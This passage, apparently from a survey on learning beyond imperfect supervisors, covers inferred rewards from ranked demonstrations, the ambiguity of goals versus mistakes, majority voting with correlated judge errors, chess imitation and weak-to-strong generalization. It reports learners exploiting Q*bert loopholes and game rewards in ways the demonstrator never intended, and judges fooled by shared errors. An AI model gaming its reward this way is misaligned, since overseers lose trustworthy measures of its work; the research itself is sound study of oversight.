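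With a reward error of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9, the second term is $2 \times 0.05 / 0.1 = 1$, so the demonstrator's shortfall must exceed 1 plus the feature-count error. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 10, and a shortfall of 1 is a tenth of that range. A discount factor of 0.99 raises this term to 10 and the range to 100, so the term is still a tenth of the range. If the learner maximises the inferred reward perfectly, the feature-count term drops out because the learner's policy scores at least as well on that reward as the best policy does. Only errors in the inferred reward can then limit its performance.

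The condition explains why poor demonstrators are easier to beat, but nobody can check it without knowing the true reward and the best policy. It also depends on the largest error in the inferred reward across all situations, including those that no demonstration reached. The inferred reward is least supported by evidence in those situations, and a learner searching for high reward may well end up in them.

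### What the Atari and robot tests found

D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks, and T-REX did so on seven of eight Atari games. The table gives the learners' average scores. Its last column, from the D-REX paper, shows a comparison learner that received a reward of 1 for every step it stayed in the game.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX | Reward for survival only |
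|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | – | – | – |
| Pong | −6 | −2.0 | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

In the robot tasks, D-REX scored 973 on HalfCheetah, compared with 188 for the demonstration. On Hopper, it averaged 2,072, compared with 1,168 for the best demonstration, but with a standard deviation of 1,574. GAIL, a standard imitation method, scored higher on Hopper, at 2,700.

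D-REX failed only on Pong, where its learner lost by an average of 9.5 points while the demonstrator won by an average of 3.7. T-REX beat its much weaker Pong demonstrations, but its fitted reward was higher for long games without a clear win or loss. A similar fault led to endless rallies in Christiano and colleagues' experiment.

The huge Q\*bert scores are weak evidence that the learners inferred the demonstrator's goal. D-REX's learner exploited a known loophole in the game that gives almost unlimited points. T-REX's learner found a repeatable way to score by getting an enemy called Coily to jump off the edge, which no demonstration had shown. T-REX's fitted reward also predicted true scores poorly on this game. The points were real, but they came from tricks that reinforcement learning found and the demonstrator was not attempting. A learner rewarded only for surviving scored 17,074.

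The survival reward uses no information about the demonstrator, yet it also beat the best demonstration given to D-REX on Beam Rider and Breakout. Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence that D-REX inferred something about the goal, because a player can survive indefinitely in those games by doing nothing, and the survival reward produced scores of 0 and 1.

Both papers report the best of three training runs, chosen by true score, so their results overstate how well the learners typically perform. The demonstrators in the table were also partly trained programs, not people. One test of T-REX used recordings of novice human players, ranked by their true scores. T-REX beat the best novice score in three of five games, including Video Pinball, where it scored 20,000 against 4,210. In Montezuma's Revenge, a maze game, it scored zero, while the best novice scored 2,600.

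### Newer work on mixed demonstrations

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 identify the good parts of demonstrations of uneven quality. *SARM* (2025) uses a reward model to estimate from camera images how much each stretch of a robot demonstration achieves, then gives the better stretches more weight in cloning. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (2026) uses demonstrators' retries to find the segments that contain mistakes, and gives those segments less weight. A learner that copies the best stretches of many demonstrations can outperform the average demonstration and perhaps even the best one. However, weighted cloning doesn't train the learner to try anything that nobody demonstrated.

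Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, estimate each demonstrator's skill and each action's quality without quality labels. They train a classifier to predict which demonstrator took an action. If skilled demonstrators choose good actions more often, these predictions carry information about which actions are good. They then use the estimated action quality as the reward for reinforcement learning.

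In the tests, six simulated demonstrators mixed actions from a fully trained policy with actions from an early version of it. When 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's actions came from the trained policy, the learner averaged 5,932 on Ant, compared with 1,816 for the demonstrations. When that share ranged from 10% to 90%, the learner scored 8,751 on HalfCheetah, below the demonstrations' average of 9,989. The data always contained some expert actions, so the Ant result shows that the method can find good behaviour among bad, but not that the learner can outperform demonstrators who are all mediocre.

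The method can also swap its labels for good and bad actions, because nothing in the unlabelled data identifies which group is the skilled one. Pan and colleagues have an expert check five of the labels, and reverse every label if most of those five are wrong. Checking only one label works about as well.

### Why behaviour cannot separate goals from mistakes

That reversal is one case of a general problem. Even a demonstrator who makes no mistakes leaves some doubt about the goal. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the standard result that behaviour determines the reward only up to bonuses that depend on the situation and cancel out along any path. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an extreme example. Setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it fits the behaviour perfectly, but this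 reward generally differs from the true one and may mislead a learner in a new environment. Watching the same person in different environments can help resolve this doubt.

When the demonstrator makes mistakes, more observation may not reveal their goal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function paired with a planner, which turns the person's goal into actions and includes all their biases. Observers see only the actions, and for any reward function there is some planner that would produce those actions.

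Consider a gardener who always walks clockwise around the edge of a garden, as the parent did in the plant-watering experiment. At least five explanations fit:

| What the gardener wants | How the gardener plans | What a learner pursuing that goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| To walk clockwise | Always picks the best step | Copy the gardener |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit | Anything |
| Not to walk clockwise | Always picks the worst step | Never walk clockwise |
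| To water many plants | Plans badly | Water more plants |
| To keep the plants dry | Plans as if the goal were to water them, and does that badly | Keep the plants dry |

A learner can water better than the gardener only if it treats some of what the gardener does as a mistake. It cannot tell from the actions which parts are mistakes, and if it guesses wrong, it can end up pursuing the opposite of what the gardener wants.

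Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the wrong ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Any such program can be used to compute the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour alone. The first three explanations in the table add only a few lines to that description, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. Reversing both the reward and the planner adds only two minus signs, so an explanation in which the goal is dry plants is about as simple as one in which the goal is watered plants. These results hold for any programming language in which such small operations are short to write.

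Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer than the first three. They argue that a realistic account of a person has to specify every bias and its strength, including, for instance, why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Whether or not the conjecture is true, a learner cannot use simplicity to choose between a goal and its opposite.

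More data cannot solve this problem, because the argument holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. For any policy the learner adopts, some reward function fits the observed behaviour and makes the learner's loss at least half of the largest possible loss.

People nevertheless infer each other's goals every day, and often agree on what they are. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as reasonable behaviour. In their example, Alice calls Bob's bet in poker. She may want the money and judge from the cards that she is ahead, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he is ahead. Knowing how she decided could reveal her goal, provided the observer can tell what her thoughts refer to. Watching her play other hands would also reveal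 it in practice, but only because the observer already assumes a great deal about how people think.

### How far rankings and assumptions help

Rankings supply some of the missing information. If a person ranks one run of the garden above another, the gardener cannot be indifferent to everything. The ranking also rules out a reward for walking clockwise if both runs have the same number of clockwise steps, because they would score equally. If the preferred run has more watered plants, a reward for keeping plants dry would reverse the ranking. Brown and colleagues calculate that each random comparison halves the set of possible rewards on average, so ten would leave about 0.1% of them. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features and that every comparison is correct.

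However, Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to rankings, because ranking is a human behavior too. A person who ranks the worse run higher by mistake gives the same answers as one who prefers it. Learning from rankings therefore still requires assuming that people usually give higher ranks to what they prefer. This is weaker than assuming that they act well, and often more believable.

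A ranking can expose a mistake only if some of the runs avoid it. If every demonstration in a driving set brakes on an empty straight, no ranking of them can show that the braking is pointless. D-REX may even reward the braking, because random actions make it rarer and D-REX assigns higher reward to behavior that noise disrupts. D-REX assumes that the demonstrator is better than random, which distinguishes the goal from its opposite but cannot distinguish a consistent mistake from a preference. Christiano and colleagues' method has an advantage here because a person judges the learner's own attempts, which may include a run without the braking.

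Another option is to make assumptions about how people err. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. A model that attributes this to a preference for immediate pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and a helper relying on that inference might delete the paper so the student could write it again.

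Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data, using simulated people with known biases. They assumed either that the person was close to optimal, which rules out the reversed goal, or that the learner knew the person's true reward on some tasks. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones. But the neural network that modeled the person's planning was inaccurate, and its errors hurt performance more than learning the biases helped.

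In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) leave out the model of planning. They train a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the reward behind it. On robot tasks, the network inferred rewards from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. They prove that with enough data the method makes the best possible use of the behaviour, provided people err in the same way in training and in use. Someone still has to know what the people in the training examples wanted, which is easy when an experimenter sets the task but much harder when people have their own goals.

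Schwarzer and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Hong and colleagues that, in tasks with continuous actions, arbitrarily small errors in the assumed model of human behaviour can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

Judgments have biases too, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) notes that a bias may affect some kinds of feedback more than others. For example, a false belief about how the world works should distort demonstrations, because demonstrating requires planning. In simulations with short-sighted judges, the learner inferred rewards more accurately when it estimated how reliably the judges chose than when it assumed a fixed reliability. Estimating reliability helps when a judge is noisy or short-sighted, but not when wrong answers can consistently impress the judge, because approval can then rise without any gain in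 correctness.

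## Averaging out supervisors' mistakes

Unlike a learner that infers a goal, a learner with many supervisors may not have to decide which of their actions were mistakes. If the supervisors give the same answer when they are right and different answers when they are wrong, the most common answer is likely to be right, and a learner that gives it can outperform every supervisor it imitates.

### The arithmetic of a vote

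Suppose three judges answer a yes/no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are right with probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$, and exactly two are right with probability $3 \times 0.6^2 \times 0.4 = 0.432$, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. For an odd number $n$ of judges who are each right with probability $p$, the majority is right with probability

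$$\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

| Each judge is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of the time | 64.8% | 75.3% | about 98% |
| 40% of the time | 35.2% | 24.7% | about 2% |

According to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, as more judges vote, the majority becomes more certain to give the answer they already tend to give. Voting therefore makes the result less accurate when the judges are wrong more often than right.

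Judges who are right 60% of the time overall may still be wrong more often than right on some questions. Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time on 80 questions out of 100, and 20% of the time on the other 20. A majority vote of eleven judges is then right 74% of the time, nearly as often as before, but no panel, however large, can exceed 80%, because adding judges makes the vote more reliably wrong on the last 20 questions.

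### When the most probable answer beats every supervisor

Zhang and colleagues apply this reasoning to a learner that only imitates. With unlimited data and the ability to represent any policy, it would copy the supervisors' pooled answers exactly, so it could not achieve transcendence, which means beating the best supervisor. To do better, the learner has to change how it picks answers from the probabilities it has learned.

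Language models have a setting for this, the temperature $\tau$. The model raises each option's probability to the power $1/\tau$, rescales the results to add up to one, and draws an option at random. A temperature of 1 leaves the learned probabilities unchanged. At 0.5, probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% become 66%, 24% and 11%. At 0.1, the leading option gets more than 99%, and near zero the model effectively always picks it.

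Zhang and colleagues prove that the learner beats every supervisor at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always picking the most probable answer does. As the temperature approaches zero, the learner's reward approaches the reward for always picking the most probable answer. If that reward is higher than the best supervisor's, the learner's reward must exceed the best supervisor's before the temperature reaches zero.

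This can happen with a single supervisor. Suppose a chess player finds the one best move 40% of the time and otherwise picks at random among 30 legal moves. The player then makes the best move 42% of the time and each other move 2% of the time. A learner that always picks the player's most probable move plays perfectly, although the player misses the best move more often than not.

A learner can also outperform several supervisors who are good at different things. Suppose two specialists each know a different half of a subject and guess among ten answers on the other half. Each scores 55%. When their answers are pooled, the right answer to every question has a probability of 55% and each wrong one 5%, so a learner that picks the most probable answer scores 100%. With 100 specialists who each know a different hundredth of the subject, the right answer still leads, but only by 10.9% to 9.9%,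 and a learner with limited data could easily miss the difference.

Pooling can help even when every supervisor is usually wrong. If two players each choose the correct move 40% of the time, but one plays blunder A the rest of the time and the other plays blunder B, the correct move has 40% of the pooled probability and each blunder has 30%. At a low enough temperature, a learner trained on both players' games would always choose the correct move, while one trained on either player's games alone would always blunder.

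### The chess models

Zhang and colleagues tested the theory on games that people played on Lichess, a free chess site, between January and October 2023. They trained language models with 50 million parameters to continue the written record of a game, using only games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The models received no board, rules or ratings, and lost if they failed to produce a legal move in five tries. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) reported in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* that the average rating on the site was 1525 and only 5% of players were below 1000.

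At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500, though the paper also gives a figure nearer 1450 for the first. By the standard Elo formula, a player rated 500 points higher than an opponent should take about 95% of the points in a match, and one rated 200 points higher about 76%. These two models surpassed their supervisors only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its supervisors.

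To rate the models, Zhang and colleagues first rated the chess program Stockfish at three difficulty levels. Stockfish played several hundred games against established Lichess bots, and these games gave the three levels ratings of 1552 ± 45, 1842 ± 45 and 2142 ± 59. Each model then played 100 games against each level, and they calculated its rating and a 95% interval from the 300 results. Gaps of 500 and 200 points are much larger than the uncertainty in Stockfish's ratings. However, the models played only Stockfish, so their ratings might be different against people.

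Zhang and colleagues also looked for the positions where the gain arose. They took 100 games played at a temperature of 0.001 by the model trained on players rated up to 1000. For every move, they drew 100 alternatives at a temperature of 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The low temperature raised this chance by 2.15 percentage points on average. Most of the gain came from a small share of positions, some of which gained more than 5 points. The model's agreement with Stockfish's first choice rose only from 23% to 30%. A weak player can lose a reasonably played game with one blunder, so avoiding a few blunders helps a lot.

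Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its supervisors' errors were too similar. In positions that occurred often enough to compare, players rated up to 1500 varied their moves less than those rated up to 1300, who varied them less than those rated up to 1000. These positions were mostly openings and endgames, since almost every middlegame position is unique. The explanation is plausible, but three models are not enough to establish it. A model of this size, playing without a board, may be unable to get much past 1500, which would also explain why the first two ended up at about the same level.

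Maia, another imitator, shows the same effect. It is a set of nine neural networks, each trained on games by players in one rating band. Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues write in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that each network plays above its band because it behaves like a committee whose members' oddities cancel out. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives a blitz rating of 1487 for the network trained on players rated around 1100.

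Zhang and colleagues are careful about what this implies. Removing errors does not produce solutions that no supervisor could have devised.

### Denoising, selection and generalization

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this effect skill denoising and distinguish it from two others, skill selection and skill generalization. To test all three, they invented a world so that a pretrained language model could not already know the answers. It had about 25,000 entities and 54,500 facts. They trained the model on paragraphs about this world written by simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs.

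**Denoising** requires the experts' errors to be independent. Each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and had a random substitute for each of the others. The model completed more than 80% of the facts correctly at a temperature of zero, but stayed close to the experts' level at a temperature of 1. On a yes/no question, 20 correct votes out of 100 would lose, but here the correct answer could win because the other 80 votes were spread over many wrong answers.

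**Selection** requires experts to write more about what they know. Abreu and colleagues prove that a copy of two experts $a$ and $b$ can beat both only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g_a(x)-g_b(x))\big] > 0,$$

where $r_a(x)$ is expert $a$'s expected reward on question $x$ and $g_a(x)$ is the probability that $a$ is the one who answers it. Suppose a cardiologist is right on 90% of heart questions and 50% of skin questions, a dermatologist is the reverse, and the two kinds are equally common. Either doctor scores 70% alone. If each answers 80% of the questions in their own field, a plain copy of their answers scores 82% without any lowering of the temperature. If each answers half of everything, the copy scores 70%. The condition is necessary but not sufficient. A doctor who is better at everything and answers most of the questions satisfies it, yet a copy of the pair would do worse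 than that doctor.

In the experiment, a model trained by experts who each knew 1% or 10% of the facts reached nearly perfect accuracy, provided there were enough experts and they kept mostly to their own topics. Abreu and colleagues describe the false beliefs as random substitutions here too, so denoising may explain part of this result.

**Generalization** concerns questions that no single expert can answer. One expert might write that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. To say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died, the learner has to combine the two facts. Abreu and colleagues argue that a learner biased toward simple rules will learn to combine facts once doing so takes less storage than memorising every two-step example. In their idealised model, that happens when the number of two-step examples exceeds the number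 of single facts plus a constant.

The results were weaker than for the other two modes. After training on 80,000 two-step examples, each answerable by a single expert, the model answered 34% of the questions that needed two experts, compared with 20% for guessing from the second half of the question alone. There were more examples than facts (54,500), so the condition held unless the fixed cost was large. The model still failed on most of the two-expert questions. Varying the phrasing of the single facts raised the score to 37%. Letting the model write down the intermediate entity raised it above 60%, because each step was then a question that some expert could answer.

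### When supervisors share a mistake

Maia's games also contain mistakes that do not cancel out. When a person makes a terrible blunder, such as leaving the queen to be captured, Maia predicts that exact blunder more than a quarter of the time. In one position that Anderson and colleagues show, the networks predict that people will play a tempting wrong move until they reach a rating of around 1500, so a committee of weaker players would vote for that move.

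Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, compared scattered and shared errors by training small language models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the probability. The largest of the main models gave it 59% when the errors were random and 49% when every error followed one false rule. The gap was wider when the models wrote out their most probable answer, with 53% correct after training on random errors and 36% after training on the false rule. In a related experiment, Krestnikov made the false rule more common than the correct one. The models gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one on 72% of problems when 60% of the training solutions followed the false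 rule, and on 90% of problems when 80% did.

Most supervisors fall somewhere between fully independent and fully shared errors. If the correlation between any two judges' errors is $\rho$, then $k$ judges reduce error about as well as

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. However large the panel, this number never exceeds $1/\rho$. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives the example of 12 judges with similar training whose biases correlate at 0.9. They remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges, but their random scatter falls to 29% of one judge's. The panel becomes much more consistent while staying almost as biased as any single member.

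Language models, which increasingly supply the labels for other models, make strongly correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors correlated at 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model (71.8%) and well below the 94% predicted for independent errors. On the 319 questions where all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Panels of ten people were equivalent to between four and six independent judges on the same kinds of task. This comparison favors people, though, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen, so a mistake that most people share counted as correct.

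A vote can even do worse than its best member. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model scored 90.5%. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes didn't show which. Averaging numerical estimates from 15 models should shrink their bias nearly fourfold if their errors are independent, but in one test in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the bias did not shrink at all.

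Choosing more varied supervisors helps only somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models, which people would most like to use as supervisors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how often two models accept the same false claim. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, both will accept 0.5% of them if their errors are independent, and up to 5% if not. With one of the paper's two methods for reading the models' internal states, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but joint acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other method, joint acceptance rose slightly.

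*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) is more encouraging. Panels selected for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels on all ten benchmarks. The improvement was largest on Humanity's Last Exam. Per 100 questions, the diverse panels gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers there, but they also gave 1.2 fewer correct answers and reached no majority on 5.5 more questions.

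Disagreement among supervisors is an unreliable guide to how far these problems extend. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that independent errors make judges disagree but largely cancel out when their scores are averaged, while a shared error makes them agree and remains in the average. The scores alone don't show whether judges agree because they are correct or because they share an error.

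### One supervisor with a consistent bias

Repeated judgments by one supervisor share that supervisor's lasting biases. For that part of the error, $\rho$ is 1, so averaging any number of labels is no better than using one. Suppose a teacher gives long essays 5 points too many, and the marks also vary at random with a standard deviation of 10 points. Averaging 100 markings of the same long essay reduces the standard deviation to 1 point but leaves the 5-point bias unchanged. A learner trained on more of this teacher's marks will reproduce the bias more precisely.

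Picking the most probable answer can then make the learner worse than its supervisor. If a chess player in some position chooses a wrong move 55% of the time and the right one 45% of the time, a faithful copy does the same, but a learner at near-zero temperature is almost never right. Zhang and colleagues' result for a single supervisor excludes this case by assuming that errors are spread evenly over all the options. A student that already knows more than its supervisor may avoid some consistent mistakes, but it can't get the better answer by averaging the labels.

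## Strong students trained on a weaker supervisor's labels

A student model may have more knowledge than its supervisor before it trains on any of the supervisor's labels. Large language models gain most of their knowledge in pretraining, when they learn to predict huge amounts of text. A shorter round of training, called fine-tuning, then directs that knowledge at a particular task. If a smaller, less capable model labels the fine-tuning data, the large model could learn to reproduce the small model's answers, including the wrong ones. It could also use the labels mainly to recognise the task, and then answer using its knowledge from pretraining. In the second case it could outperform its supervisor, which is called weak-to-strong generalization.

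### The 2023 experiments

The name comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They worked at OpenAI and wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, for instance when a system writes a million lines of code that nobody can reliably check. To study the problem with the models of the time, they let a small model stand in for the person:

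1. Fine-tune a small model on ground truth. This model is the supervisor, and it labels a fresh set of examples.
2. Fine-tune a much larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels alone.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on ground truth. Its score is the ceiling.

The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three scores:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

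If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling model 84%, the PGR is 12/24, or 50%. The PGR is zero if the student only matches its supervisor and 100% if it reaches the ceiling. Scores of 60%, 61% and 62% also give a PGR of 50%, but with such a small gap, chance alone can change the result a lot.

Burns and colleagues tried many pairings of supervisor and student on three kinds of task. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took roughly ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

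| Task | PGR with plain fine-tuning | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes/no language questions | Above 20% even for very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles (find the best first move) | Near zero for the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | A chain of intermediate models |
| Reward modelling (predict which ChatGPT answer people preferred) | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations |

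Students beat their supervisors in almost every pairing. On the language questions, PGR rose as the student grew, but on chess it fell when a larger student learned from the same supervisor. The chess result is discouraging for anyone hoping to supervise a far more capable system.

Plain fine-tuning penalises the student whenever it departs from a label. The confidence loss adds a term that strengthens the student's confidence in its own answer, even when that answer contradicts the label. On the language questions, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% when the smallest supervisor trained the largest student. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

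For chess, Burns and colleagues had the smallest model label data for a slightly larger one, which then labelled data for the next. Accuracy kept rising with student size instead of levelling off. The same method helped little on the language questions and not at all on reward modelling. Reward modelling did improve when they first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which answers people had preferred. This added roughly 10 to 20 points of PGR, measured against a ceiling model given the same extra training.

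### Signs of copying

The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. With plain fine-tuning, their rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of questions and the student agrees with it on 80%. At most 70 points of that agreement can be on correct answers, so at least 10 points must be shared mistakes.

Copying also increased during training. When the gap between the models was large, the student's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen every example once. Because no example had been repeated yet, the student was probably learning the supervisor's general pattern of errors rather than memorising repeated examples. To measure the effect, Burns and colleagues used ground truth to stop training when the student's accuracy peaked, which a real supervisor could not do. This raised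 PGR by about 5 points on reward modelling and 15 on the language questions, compared with training to the end.

Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models from limited data. The confidence loss reduced copying further, mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few cases, the student matched the ground truth more closely than the labels it had trained on.

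Two other measurements suggest that the students were mostly showing ability they already had. On many of seven language tasks, the largest models did about as well after seeing five correctly answered examples in a prompt as after fine-tuning on ground truth. Five examples are enough to identify a task but hardly enough to learn it from. The other measurement used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads answers from a model's activations. A probe trained on ground truth was right 72% of the time on the original models and 78% after they had been fine-tuned on the weak supervisor's labels, so training on flawed labels had made the correct answers easier to read from the activations. Full fine-tuning on ground truth reached 82%.

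Burns and colleagues give two reasons why their results may be too optimistic about human supervisors. First, human supervisors may be easier to copy than small models. The students in the experiments had no special training in predicting small models' errors, but a model pretrained on human writing has had much practice predicting what people will say. It might therefore learn from human supervision to give the answer a person would give. Second, the pretraining data already contained human-level work, and probably some questions much like the test questions. A future system's pretraining data might contain no such examples of superhuman abilities, which could make those abilities harder to bring out.

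They partly addressed the second concern with image models. An older image classifier, AlexNet, labelled pictures for a student that had been pretrained on images without category labels. The student did much better than AlexNet, so a weak supervisor can bring out an ability even when the pretraining data didn't include the answers.

### Mistakes the student cannot express

As noted earlier, a student that can express only certain patterns filters out the label errors that do not fit them. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned this into a theorem about numerical predictions. They define the misfit as the error the student still makes on the supervisor's labels after training on them. Under certain assumptions,

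$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \text{supervisor's error} - \text{misfit},$$

where each error is a mean squared difference.

We can picture each possible set of answers as a point in a room. The student can reach only points on the floor, and the true answers are one of those points. The supervisor's answers are a point 4 units above the floor and 3 units to the side of the truth. By Pythagoras's theorem, they are 5 units from the truth, so the supervisor's squared error is 25. Training moves the student to the point on the floor closest to the supervisor's, which is directly below it. The student is now 3 units from the truth, with a squared error of 9. The misfit between student and supervisor is 4 squared, or 16, which equals the reduction in squared error. Training removed only the part of the supervisor's error that the student could not express. A student trained on ground truth would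 have no error here, so the PGR, calculated from errors, is 16/25, or 64%.

The proof extends this picture to curved sets. Let $w$ be the supervisor's answers, $s$ the student's and $t$ the truth. Then

$$\|w-t\|^2 = \|w-s\|^2 + \|s-t\|^2 + 2\langle w-s,\; s-t\rangle.$$

The last term cannot be negative, because a small step from $s$ towards $t$ would then bring the student closer to $w$, and $s$ is already the closest point the student can reach. The supervisor's error is therefore at least the misfit plus the student's error.

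This argument needs four assumptions:

- The measure of error is the squared difference.
- The student's possible answers form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two of them is also possible. This holds if training adjusts only the last, linear layer of a network.
- The student can express the truth.
- Training finds the best possible fit to the supervisor over all cases, not just a sample.

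Charikar and colleagues also prove a version without the last two assumptions, but it adds error terms that can be large. If the student's best possible squared error is $\varepsilon$, one term grows with $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Others are inversely proportional to the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving them takes 16 times as many labels. The measured gain still followed the misfit closely in experiments on synthetic and real data.

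Measuring the misfit requires only the labels and the student's answers. It can safely be read as a gain only if the student can express the truth, or nearly so. If the supervisor's labels were perfect and the student could not express them, the misfit would be just as large, but the student would be worse than its supervisor.

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*. The theorem's student outperforms its supervisor because it cannot reproduce the supervisor's answers, so it may have different limitations rather than greater ability. A student that can express everything its supervisor can would have no misfit once fully trained, and therefore no gain. Such a student needs something else to keep it from learning the supervisor's mistakes.

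### Stopping early and smoothing

Early stopping can do this. Medvedev and colleagues studied a small supervisor and a much larger student, both two-layer networks with a random first layer that training leaves alone. The student learns some patterns in the labels faster than others. After training for a time $t$, it has learned a share

$$1-e^{-\lambda t}$$

of a pattern, where $\lambda$ is larger for patterns that are more prominent in the student's own features. Suppose the true signal has $\lambda = 1$ and the supervisor's errors have $\lambda = 0.01$. At $t = 5$, the student has learned 99% of the signal but only 5% of the errors. At $t = 500$, it has learned more than 99% of both and is almost a copy.

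In one simulation, a student with 16,384 units learned from supervisors with 16 to 256 units. When training stopped at the best time, a student whose supervisor had an error of 0.2 reached an error of about 0.06, on a scale where always answering zero scores 1. The advantage disappeared when training continued to the end. It also depends on the supervisor's errors lying mostly in patterns the student learns slowly, because the student would learn errors in fast-learned patterns along with the signal.

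Medvedev and colleagues also prove a limit. If the supervisor is the best its features allow and has error $L$, the student's error is at least

$$\tfrac14\left(\sqrt{1+3L}-\sqrt{1-L}\right)^2.$$

For a good supervisor with an error of 0.1, this allows a student's error as low as 0.009. For a supervisor with an error of 0.9, which has learned almost nothing, the student's error cannot fall below 0.65. If that supervisor instead starts a chain of students, each trained on the previous one's labels, the error cannot fall below 0.47. These limits apply to this simple kind of network, and nobody has shown that they apply to language models.

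Regularization has a similar effect to early stopping. It penalizes large weights, so the model ignores faint patterns in its data, many of which are noise. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can compensate for a supervisor whose penalty is too small. The supervisor fits noise in its training data, and the student smooths some of it away. A student can also outperform its supervisor if the student's penalty is better suited to the task.

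*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that, as the amount of data grows, the student's error can fall at a faster rate than the supervisor's, and can keep falling even when the supervisor's error does not approach zero. But if the supervisor's settings are optimal, the student's error cannot fall at a faster rate than the supervisor's. Some of the student's apparent advantage may therefore come from correcting for a badly tuned supervisor.

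### Too many labels

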